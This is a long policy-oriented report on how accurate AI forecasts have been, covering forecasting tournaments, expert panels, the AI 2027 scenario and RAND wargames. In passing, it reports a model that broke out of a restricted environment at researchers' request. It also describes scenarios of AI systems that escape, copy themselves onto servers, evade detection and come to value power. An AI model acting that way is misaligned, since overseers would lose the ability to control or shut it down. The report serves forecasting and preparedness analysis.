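Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI systems' test scores and AI companies' revenues would rise, and have overestimated some slower changes, such as the growth of public concern. These forecasts looked up to about three years ahead. Nobody can yet score longer-range forecasts, such as when machines will outperform people at every task. Researchers can only track how these predictions change, and in one survey the median date moved by 13 years in a single year.

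### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By the time of the institute's accuracy review, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how much probability each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

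| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes give 9% to something that happens, but four such misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four. The outcomes were linked, so the implied chance is higher, but it is at most 2.3%. Some allowance for hindsight is still needed, since anyone who looks through 38 outcomes will find a few surprises.

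The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but perhaps only because they expected fast progress in their own fields. The same optimism made their forecasts about green technology less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions.

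Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the median still did not beat the rule. The rule had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen.

Forecasters made the same error about AI in earlier contests. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH and MMLU. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they underestimated progress, and did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023, but were still closer than AI experts. The experts were the more accurate group in the 2022 tournament, though everyone's forecasts were too low there as well.

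### Forecasting 2025 from a year away

A later survey produced much more accurate forecasts of benchmark results. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports on a survey, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most respondents came through the organiser's newsletter and its posts on X, and the group was not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

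Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Question | When the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
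| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts are impressive, but some respondents answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through the survey. The model's reported scores of 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified left those respondents with much less to predict. The RE-Bench result is also uncertain because it covers only five of the seven tasks and leaves out some of the strongest models.

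The least accurate benchmark forecasts were for Cybench. Epoch AI suggests, based on the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts, that some did not extend the existing trend, while others thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

In this survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. The 2022 tournament likewise found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. Recent accuracy scores therefore don't help a minister much in deciding whose forecasts about the 2030s to trust.

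### The expert panel's early results

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has collected forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies. Few of LEAP's questions have reached their deadlines, but AI has already exceeded some of the forecasts.

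In late 2025 the median expert surveyed predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader commented below the article that this was only 5 problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved 3 between them, although no single model had solved more than one.

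Something similar happened with METR's time horizons. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR posted a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports both the forecast and METR's result.

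### The Riemann hypothesis

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve another of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved at the time. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 10% or less and another quarter said 50% or more.

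On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof came 14 months after the survey closed and 13 months before the first deadline.

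The 10% forecast may still be scored as accurate. LEAP's question resolves through reports from the Clay Institute, whose rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and its recognition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he gave only 2% for 2027 because of this rule, but 40% for 2030. If LEAP applies the rule strictly, the answer for 2027 will be "no". The 2030 answer could also be "no", since the Clay Institute took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the first of the problems to be solved. But LEAP's question requires only credible reports from the institute that someone has found a solution, so a statement before formal recognition might be enough.

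A forecast of 10% has a Brier score of 0.01 if the answer is "no" and 0.81 if it is "yes". An excellent score on this question would mostly reflect how carefully forecasters had read the prize rules.

The experts who gave low probabilities had very different reasons. Many correctly pointed to the two-year wait. Others thought current AI could not produce the deep new ideas such a problem needs, which now looks wrong. An official who saw only the median could not have told these groups apart, and might have taken "10% by 2027" as a judgement about what AI could do by then.

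Many of the experts who gave high forecasts relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might solve a Millennium problem within about 18 months. The timing was nearly right, but a rival company produced the proof, and press reports had suggested that DeepMind was working on a different problem, the Navier–Stokes equation.

Forecasters also had a clue earlier in 2026, when Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In the attempt, it raised the proven minimum share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* fairly described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago", but forecasters might have learned more from what the failed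 attempt showed about the AI.

On Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, 225 people gave a 40% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem, whenever that happened. This question has no deadline, but it leaves unclear whether AI "solved" a problem if a mathematician guided it, as Alpöge did.

### Revenue, adoption and harm

The respondents to the 2025 survey were unusually optimistic about AI's progress, yet they predicted only about half of the three companies' actual revenue. Epoch AI traces part of the error to an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion a year, when revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many respondents also expected revenue to only double or triple, and it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey,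 wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

Forecasts of physical deployment, by contrast, seem too high. LEAP's median expert predicted that driverless cars would provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from about 0.27% when the panel answered. In November 2026 Waymo, the main operator, was giving more than half a million rides a week, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…*. That is about 71,000 a day, or roughly 0.5% of the 13.6 million daily ride-hailing trips that LEAP estimated Americans take. Waymo's share would have to grow about 14-fold in little more than a year to reach the forecast, unless other companies made up the difference. Mayland predicted 2.2% because he expected regulation and manufacturing to slow deployment, but even that now looks high.

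Forecasts about harm are the hardest to assess. Respondents to the 2025 survey forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to show much. A fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category.

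Epoch AI concludes that respondents underestimated how much models could help non-experts with biological weapons. But OpenAI's rating is a judgement about danger, not a record of harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly affect completion of a core set of biology tasks. Later models may be more helpful, or OpenAI may have chosen a cautious rating. Either way, the survey cannot show whether forecasters overestimate or underestimate actual harm.

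Roughly, people tend to underestimate progress that developers can make on their own and overestimate changes that depend on regulators, factories or public attention. Revenue fits this pattern less well because it depends on customers. Correcting every capability forecast upwards would also be risky. Applying that lesson from the 2022 tournament to the 2025 survey would have worsened the SWE-Bench forecast, which was already too high.

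### Dates that nobody can score yet

The main evidence on the accuracy of longer-range forecasts is how the answers change from one survey to the next. Katja Grace and colleagues had also surveyed AI researchers in 2022, a year before the survey described earlier. Between the two surveys, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The two shifts were similar in proportion. Measured from the year of each survey, the first date went from 38 to 24 years away and the second from 142 to 93, so both became a little over a third closer.

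Sarma and colleagues report that wording can shift answers by a similar amount, 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. For example, people do not necessarily give consistent answers when one survey asks for the year in which the chance reaches 50% and another asks for the chance by 2040. A 13-year gap between two surveys is therefore better evidence that opinions have changed if both asked the same question, and may mean very little if they did not.

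The background figures given with a question may also affect the answers. LEAP told its panel that generative AI assisted with about 2% of American work hours, and the median expert forecast 18% by 2030. A later version of the source gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. The panel might have answered differently if it had been shown 4% instead.

Forecasts can also be misread. LEAP asked what share of panelists would choose each of three scenarios for 2030, but Murphy and colleagues reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses this problem.

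The institute's latest AGI forecasts, published in June 2026, need similar care. LEAP defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

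Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). The experts' conditional chance was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between the two gives about 2057, seven years later than the headline date of 2050. This is only approximate, because it combines medians from different answers.

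The 264 experts and superforecasters on the panel who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 on average, and the superforecasters raised theirs more. The superforecasters had been the more sceptical group in 2022, but by 2026 they expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

Individual forecasters have been less consistent. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), the people it tracks mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also moved its dates slightly earlier in mid-2026, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These reversals are a reason not to treat the latest movement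 as a trend. A forecaster who can already tell that their next revision will be to an earlier date should have an earlier date now.

Leaders of AI companies give much earlier dates than the panel. In late 2025, Murphy and colleagues summarised these leaders' predictions as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. In October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years and said he was "updating nearer and nearer", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's November 2026 report *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

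Different definitions probably explain part of the gap between these dates and LEAP's 2050. "Minimal AGI" sounds like a much lower bar than beating 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Company leaders are worth listening to because they see unreleased models, but they also raise money on the promise of AI, so their forecasts call for caution. Their public statements are hard to score because the leaders rarely specify who would decide whether a forecast came true. Hassabis has at least proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity.

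A partial check will come from a question in the 2022 tournament about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and subject experts 9%, though only five of those experts answered.

### Questions that nobody asked

An accuracy score covers only the questions that somebody thought to ask. Five of the 2025 survey's 11 questions were about benchmarks, four about OpenAI's risk ratings, one about revenue and one about public concern. None was about whether a Chinese company would catch up with the leading American ones, so the respondents' scores don't reflect whether they expected this. On the day the survey closed, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a downloadable model that came close to OpenAI's best public model.

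Forecasting questions whose answers can be checked also tend to miss much of what a government needs to know. The survey question most relevant to the minister's response unit was the one about OpenAI's autonomy rating. Even a perfect forecast of that rating would not have shown whether a model was likely to copy itself onto rented computers, or whether anyone in Britain could then shut those computers down.

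LEAP tried to find missing questions by asking panelists in its first survey to describe AI's main cognitive limitations in their own words. It offered $200 prizes for the best answers and encouraged panelists to name important limitations that others would overlook. The institute grouped the replies into seven limitations, such as poor long-term memory, and in the next survey asked what share of the panel would consider each one serious in 2030. A government could do the same with AI incidents by asking a varied group what might go wrong before asking how likely it is. This would still miss anything that nobody in the group thought of.

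## How accurate have published AI scenarios been?

*AI 2027*, the best-documented scenario forecast, was mostly right about the direction of events in 2025 but expected them too soon. Its authors found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. By November 2026, however, they thought that the scenario's central trend, AI speeding up AI research, was five months ahead of schedule. Such verdicts depend heavily on which claims a grader picks and how much each one counts. The few available comparisons don't show whether scenarios or surveys of forecasters are more accurate.

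### How to grade a story

As with *Global Trends*, a fair grader lists every claim before checking any, and also decides beforehand what would settle each one. One way to score the claims is to compare dates. If a test score rises from 40 to 60 in six months in the scenario but takes a year to do so in reality, progress went at 0.5 times the scenario's pace. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) uses this kind of multiplier and then stretches the rest of the scenario's calendar to match. The method gives credit for the right events on the wrong dates, but it can be too generous, because a grader can always count a predicted event that never happens as late rather than wrong.

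A scenario's success rate also depends on which claims are counted. Suppose a grader lists 50 claims and finds 25 on track, 5 behind, 10 unclear and 10 not yet due. The success rate is 50% of all the claims, 62.5% of those that are due, or 83% of those with a clear answer.

Easy claims inflate a scenario's measured accuracy. In *AI 2027*, a company trains its model to follow a written document about how it should behave. Lifland and Kokotajlo concede that this was already true when they published the story and was "an easy one". Vague claims are hard to test. In the story, AI systems in 2025 "function more like employees", and it is hard to think of an observation that would clearly prove this wrong.

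Even a definite event can match more than one passage in a scenario. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, an ability that emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares this with a passage of *AI 2027* set in late 2025, in which a model trained to write code also becomes a good hacker. It also compares Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos to about 40 organisations with a passage set in January 2027, in which a company keeps its newest model internal. Mythos came about four months later than the first passage and nine months earlier than the second.

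Some of FutureSearch's matches are looser. In the story, people sympathetic to AI safety are sidelined or fired in May 2027. FutureSearch sees a parallel in the Pentagon's February 2026 decision to designate all of Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The politics may be similar, but hardly anyone reading that passage in 2025 would have predicted the designation. FutureSearch acknowledges that it can't measure how many of the story's details were right.

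### Who wrote AI 2027, and how likely they thought it

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the story. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a superforecaster who ranked first on RAND's forecasting site; Thomas Larsen, who had run an AI policy group; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialised in AI hardware; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing.

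In the story, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to accelerate AI research, and AI far surpasses people by about the end of that year. China steals the leading American model, and both countries cut corners on safety to stay ahead. The race continues in one ending and slows down in the other, more hopeful one.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the months to mid-2025, then discarded the finished draft and wrote it again. They drew on trends, wargames and expert comments, and their stated goal was "predictive accuracy".

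*AI 2027* describes somewhat faster progress than its writers expected. According to Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median date for the takeoff moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and his co-writers had later medians. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies roughly a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast.

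Writing a scenario step by step from the present can make its events happen too early. Suppose a scenario has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of taking 3 months, a 30% chance of taking 6 months and a 20% chance of taking a year. A writer who picks the most likely length for each step will write a scenario that lasts 15 months. But the most likely total is 27 months, and the chance that all five steps take only 3 months each is about 3%. Kokotajlo's team also forecast the dates numerically in separate work, so this effect is at most part of the reason their scenario's events came earlier than their median forecasts.

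The details of AI 2027's plot are much less likely than its general direction. In the story, the AI systems come to value power, resources and other things useful for almost any purpose as ends in themselves. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the team gave this perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, and points out that any specific guess about an AI's goals would be unlikely.

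### The first year

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025 in February 2026. Some of the main results were:

| In the story | In reality |
|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified reaches 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
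| Leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its American rivals | 0–2 months |
| Computing power grows rapidly | Mostly on pace, though probably not for the largest training run |

The 65% figure comes from averaging the results within each topic and then averaging the topics. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the 15 individual predictions instead, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, a topic they did not consider very central.

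Suppose, for example, that all seven computing predictions are exactly on pace, and the other eight, spread over four topics, are at half pace. Averaging all 15 predictions gives (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 15 = 0.73, while averaging the five topics gives (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.60. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the method that made their own scenario look less accurate, so it is hard to accuse them of favoring themselves, but it would have been better to fix the weights before seeing the results.

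They judged most of the story's qualitative claims to be on pace, but its claim about the leading company's advantage was wrong. The error matters for policy because a company with a nine-month lead can pause for a few months and still be ahead, while a company with only a one-month lead would probably fall behind.

The result for time horizons depends on which of the team's predictions is used. With the scenario, the team published a curve showing how the length of coding tasks that AI could complete would grow. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace this curve predicted. But the curve contained an error and did not match the team's forecasting model. Against a typical run of the model, chosen from those that reach superhuman coding in March 2027 as the scenario does, the time horizon grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace.

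Curves like this are very sensitive to small changes. The team had assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 15% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, all the later ones, however many there are, fit into a finite period:

4 × (1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + …) = 4 / 0.15 ≈ 27 months

If each doubling takes only 10% less time, the limit is 4 / 0.10 = 40 months, more than a year later. In June 2025 a blogger called titotal published a long critique of the forecasting model. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* conceded "a few mistakes" but rejected most of the criticism. The 0.66 figure is a fairer test of what readers were told, since they saw the graph, but 1.04 is more useful for judging whether to trust the model.

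The hardest quantity to grade was how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research, because nobody can observe it directly. This speedup drives the plot of the story, where it reaches 1.9 times by the end of 2026. METR ran a randomised trial with early-2025 tools and found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. In a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff gave a median estimate that AI doubled their coding speed, which would speed up research as a whole by much less. Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of what the speedup had been in early 2025, and concluded that by the end of the year it had only reached the level they had originally assumed for the start of the story.

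### Later gradings and revisions

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an independent review from autumn 2025, found that reality was only about a month behind the scenario. The review covered only predictions for mid-2025, which it calls "the easiest predictions to verify". A scenario's first few months are a weak test of its accuracy, because its writers can foresee most of what will happen in that period when they publish.

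By July 2026, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace closer to 75%. The story's takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the story's pace, these become about 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from December 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo's adjusted dates in February were later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

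For the minister considering an AI response unit, the most relevant passage is set in January 2027. The company's safety team finds that its newest model, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. Stretching the calendar in the same way moves this finding to between August and December 2027. FutureSearch judged in April 2026 that Mythos had not reached that level, although it had broken out of a restricted environment when researchers told it to try. Even December 2027 would leave little time to pass new laws. But the stretched date has no probability attached, so the minister would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

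The team's forecasts changed much more than the grading did. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for software work. Between January and April, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

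Part of the change came from METR's data, which led Kokotajlo to think the time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and so lowered the 80% time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one. That is about 1.6 fewer doublings, which at 4 months each brings the date forward by about six months. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had been more sceptical than Kokotajlo's team in the original timeline forecasts, moved its date for a similar milestone only from 2032 to 2031. It still expected commercial distractions and government friction to slow progress, and noted that China had played a much smaller part than in the scenario.

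In November 2026 the team moved its dates again, mainly because of a METR report on Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, which would make the speedup due to AI about 1.72 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

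Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All six now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They use the term to mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

The five-month figure is sensitive to its assumptions. If the total speedup were 1.5, the bottom of METR's interval, the part due to AI would be 1.4. If the total were 1.9 but AI accounted for only half of the extra speed, the part due to AI would be about 1.45. METR's estimate of the total ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests are. The public version of METR's report also omits the evidence that growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, and the estimate covers only one company.

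This result was unlikely under the team's forecasting model. In August, even its most aggressive version implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues treat this as a failure of the model and offer several possible explanations, though METR's estimate could also be too high. If METR's estimate is right, the original story predicted its central trend more accurately than the more cautious model that replaced it.

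### Compared with surveyed forecasters

Two quantities allow a direct comparison between *AI 2027* and the 421 people who forecast 2025 in AI Digest's survey:

| | *AI 2027* | Result | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 88% by the end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue | $18 billion (leading company) | About $20 billion | $16 billion (three companies) | $30.4 billion |

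Both forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. The story's error was worse than the raw scores suggest, because the story predicted that the best score would rise 13 percentage points in about three months, from 72% to 85%, and it rose only 2.5. The best score was still below 85% at the end of the year. The survey's median forecast, made almost a year ahead, was 7 points too high.

The story's revenue figure was about 10% too low, and the survey's was almost 50% too low. The respondents' median forecast for three companies combined was lower than the story's figure for one. But the story came out in April, so its writers had up to four more months of news than the respondents, and the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure. The two groups also weren't entirely separate, since Lifland co-founded AI Digest.

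The score is therefore one each. Even if the story had won on both questions, that would be weak evidence, because two equally good forecasters would produce a clean sweep for one side or the other half the time. A proper comparison would need dozens of questions with the same deadlines, answered by both sides on the same day. The story would also need to give ranges, because a single figure can't show whether its authors were overconfident.

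There is some evidence that people who expected fast AI progress have made more accurate forecasts recently. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of events. It found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and mostly only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic. Todd suggests that someone who read the leaders' "six months" as 6 to 18 months would have forecast well. *AI 2027* has a similar record so far, as most of the developments it predicted have happened, but somewhat late.

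### Two earlier stories

Kokotajlo had written an earlier story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Alexander calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. Two events happened in late 2022, earlier than the story predicted. AI matched strong human players at the negotiation game Diplomacy (predicted for 2025), and the United States restricted chip exports to China (predicted for mid-2024). Kokotajlo also expected a wave of effective AI propaganda, which did not happen. Respondents to forecasting surveys made similar errors, underestimating what AI could do and overestimating its effects on the public.

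Alexander judged the story generously in Astral Codex Ten, since he was working with Kokotajlo by then. Survivorship bias is also a problem, because nobody has counted the blog posts from 2021 that predicted badly. Still, the story is hard to dismiss as luck, because it contained many connected claims about a technology few people were then using.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. This long essay is more an argument than a story, but it includes dated predictions. Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected an enormous build-up of computing power, followed by an American government project to develop AGI in 2027 or 2028. The build-up is happening. According to the Government Office for Science, capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. The predicted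 dates for AGI and the government project have not yet passed.

Aschenbrenner's clearest miss was expecting open models to fall behind as leading companies kept their methods secret. The Government Office for Science reports that an open model now matches the best closed ones after about three months. The best models are still closed, so he was partly right. But he used the claim to argue that locking down American laboratories would preserve a lasting national advantage, and a three-month lead is not much of one. When a claim can be read in two ways, it seems fairest to grade the reading that the author's conclusions depend on.

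### What the British scenarios missed

The British government's 2023 scenarios run to 2030 and have no likelihoods attached, so nobody can score them. But the Government Office for Science listed its changes for the 2026 edition, which gives some idea of how well the first set had matched later developments. The office kept the original critical uncertainties almost unchanged, so the planners seem to have picked the right factors, but they did less well on the range of outcomes.

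The clearest example is the low end of the range for AI capability. In 2023, the moderately capable systems in "AI Wild West" scored 3 out of 5 for capability. The scenario's successor, "Open Frontier", scores 1, because the office now counts such a future as a slowdown. The office also replaced "AI Disappoints" with "Slow Burn", because it considers AI unlikely to "conclusively disappoint" even if progress slows. A department that tested its plans against "AI Disappoints" in 2024 was preparing for a future that the office has since dropped from its scenarios.

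The planners also did not anticipate an intermediate level of access. Every 2023 scenario scored either 1 or 5 on access, meaning the best models were either tightly held or available to almost anyone. By 2026 a few companies led, but downloadable models were close behind. DeepSeek trained its January 2025 model for a fraction of what Western competitors spent, and China has since led in open models.

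Other changes correct mistakes that could have been caught without hindsight. The Government Office for Science originally scored the use of AI in "AI Disrupts the Workforce" at only 3 out of 5. It has raised this to 5, because firms must adopt AI before it can replace many workers. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", one system may be so capable that nobody can evaluate it across all its uses, yet the office gave the scenario 4 out of 5 for safety. Its successor, "Take-Off", scores 1. The planners had also excluded largely benign futures, a gap that the new, more hopeful "Augmented Growth" scenario fills.

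The revision may have left a new gap. The office merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI", in which developers release highly capable open models, into "Take-Off", in which a few American companies control the best systems. As a result, no scenario in the 2026 set combines AI that outperforms experts with models that anyone can download. It is hard to see why the office left this combination out, since open models are only about three months behind and the minister's response unit would have the most copies to find in such a future.

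## What do AI wargames and tabletop exercises show?

Exercises about AI crises can expose missing powers, plans and information, but they can't show how likely a crisis is or how it would probably end. Role-playing has predicted the outcomes of some real disputes about twice as well as unaided judgement. When simulating most of those disputes, the players took opposing sides and negotiated with each other, whereas in RAND's AI exercises nobody plays China, the AI company or the AI.

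### Inside one exercise

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that lasts two hours, involves ten to 16 players and requires no preparation. The players usually act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president. Each player represents a department's interests but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has run it. A facilitator chairs the meeting as the National Security Advisor. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

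In the Two Moonshots scenario, the players first hear from US intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They question a briefer, discuss what the news means for American security, and consider options their fictional staffs have prepared. In the second turn, a leading American company says its system has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks for direct government support. The players make another recommendation to the president, then look back at their earlier one.

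RAND ran its Two Moonshots scenario six times. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that players often recommended investing in AI and relaxing energy regulations. Players also discussed giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

Players disagreed largely because they had different beliefs about AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain an advantage wanted a response so fast that it would bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

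A two-hour discussion can show officials how much of their policy depends on whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage, though it can't settle that question. Analysts could then study it before a crisis. Players also wanted a way to check technical claims, because in both turns they had to act on claims they could not test.

### What players found missing

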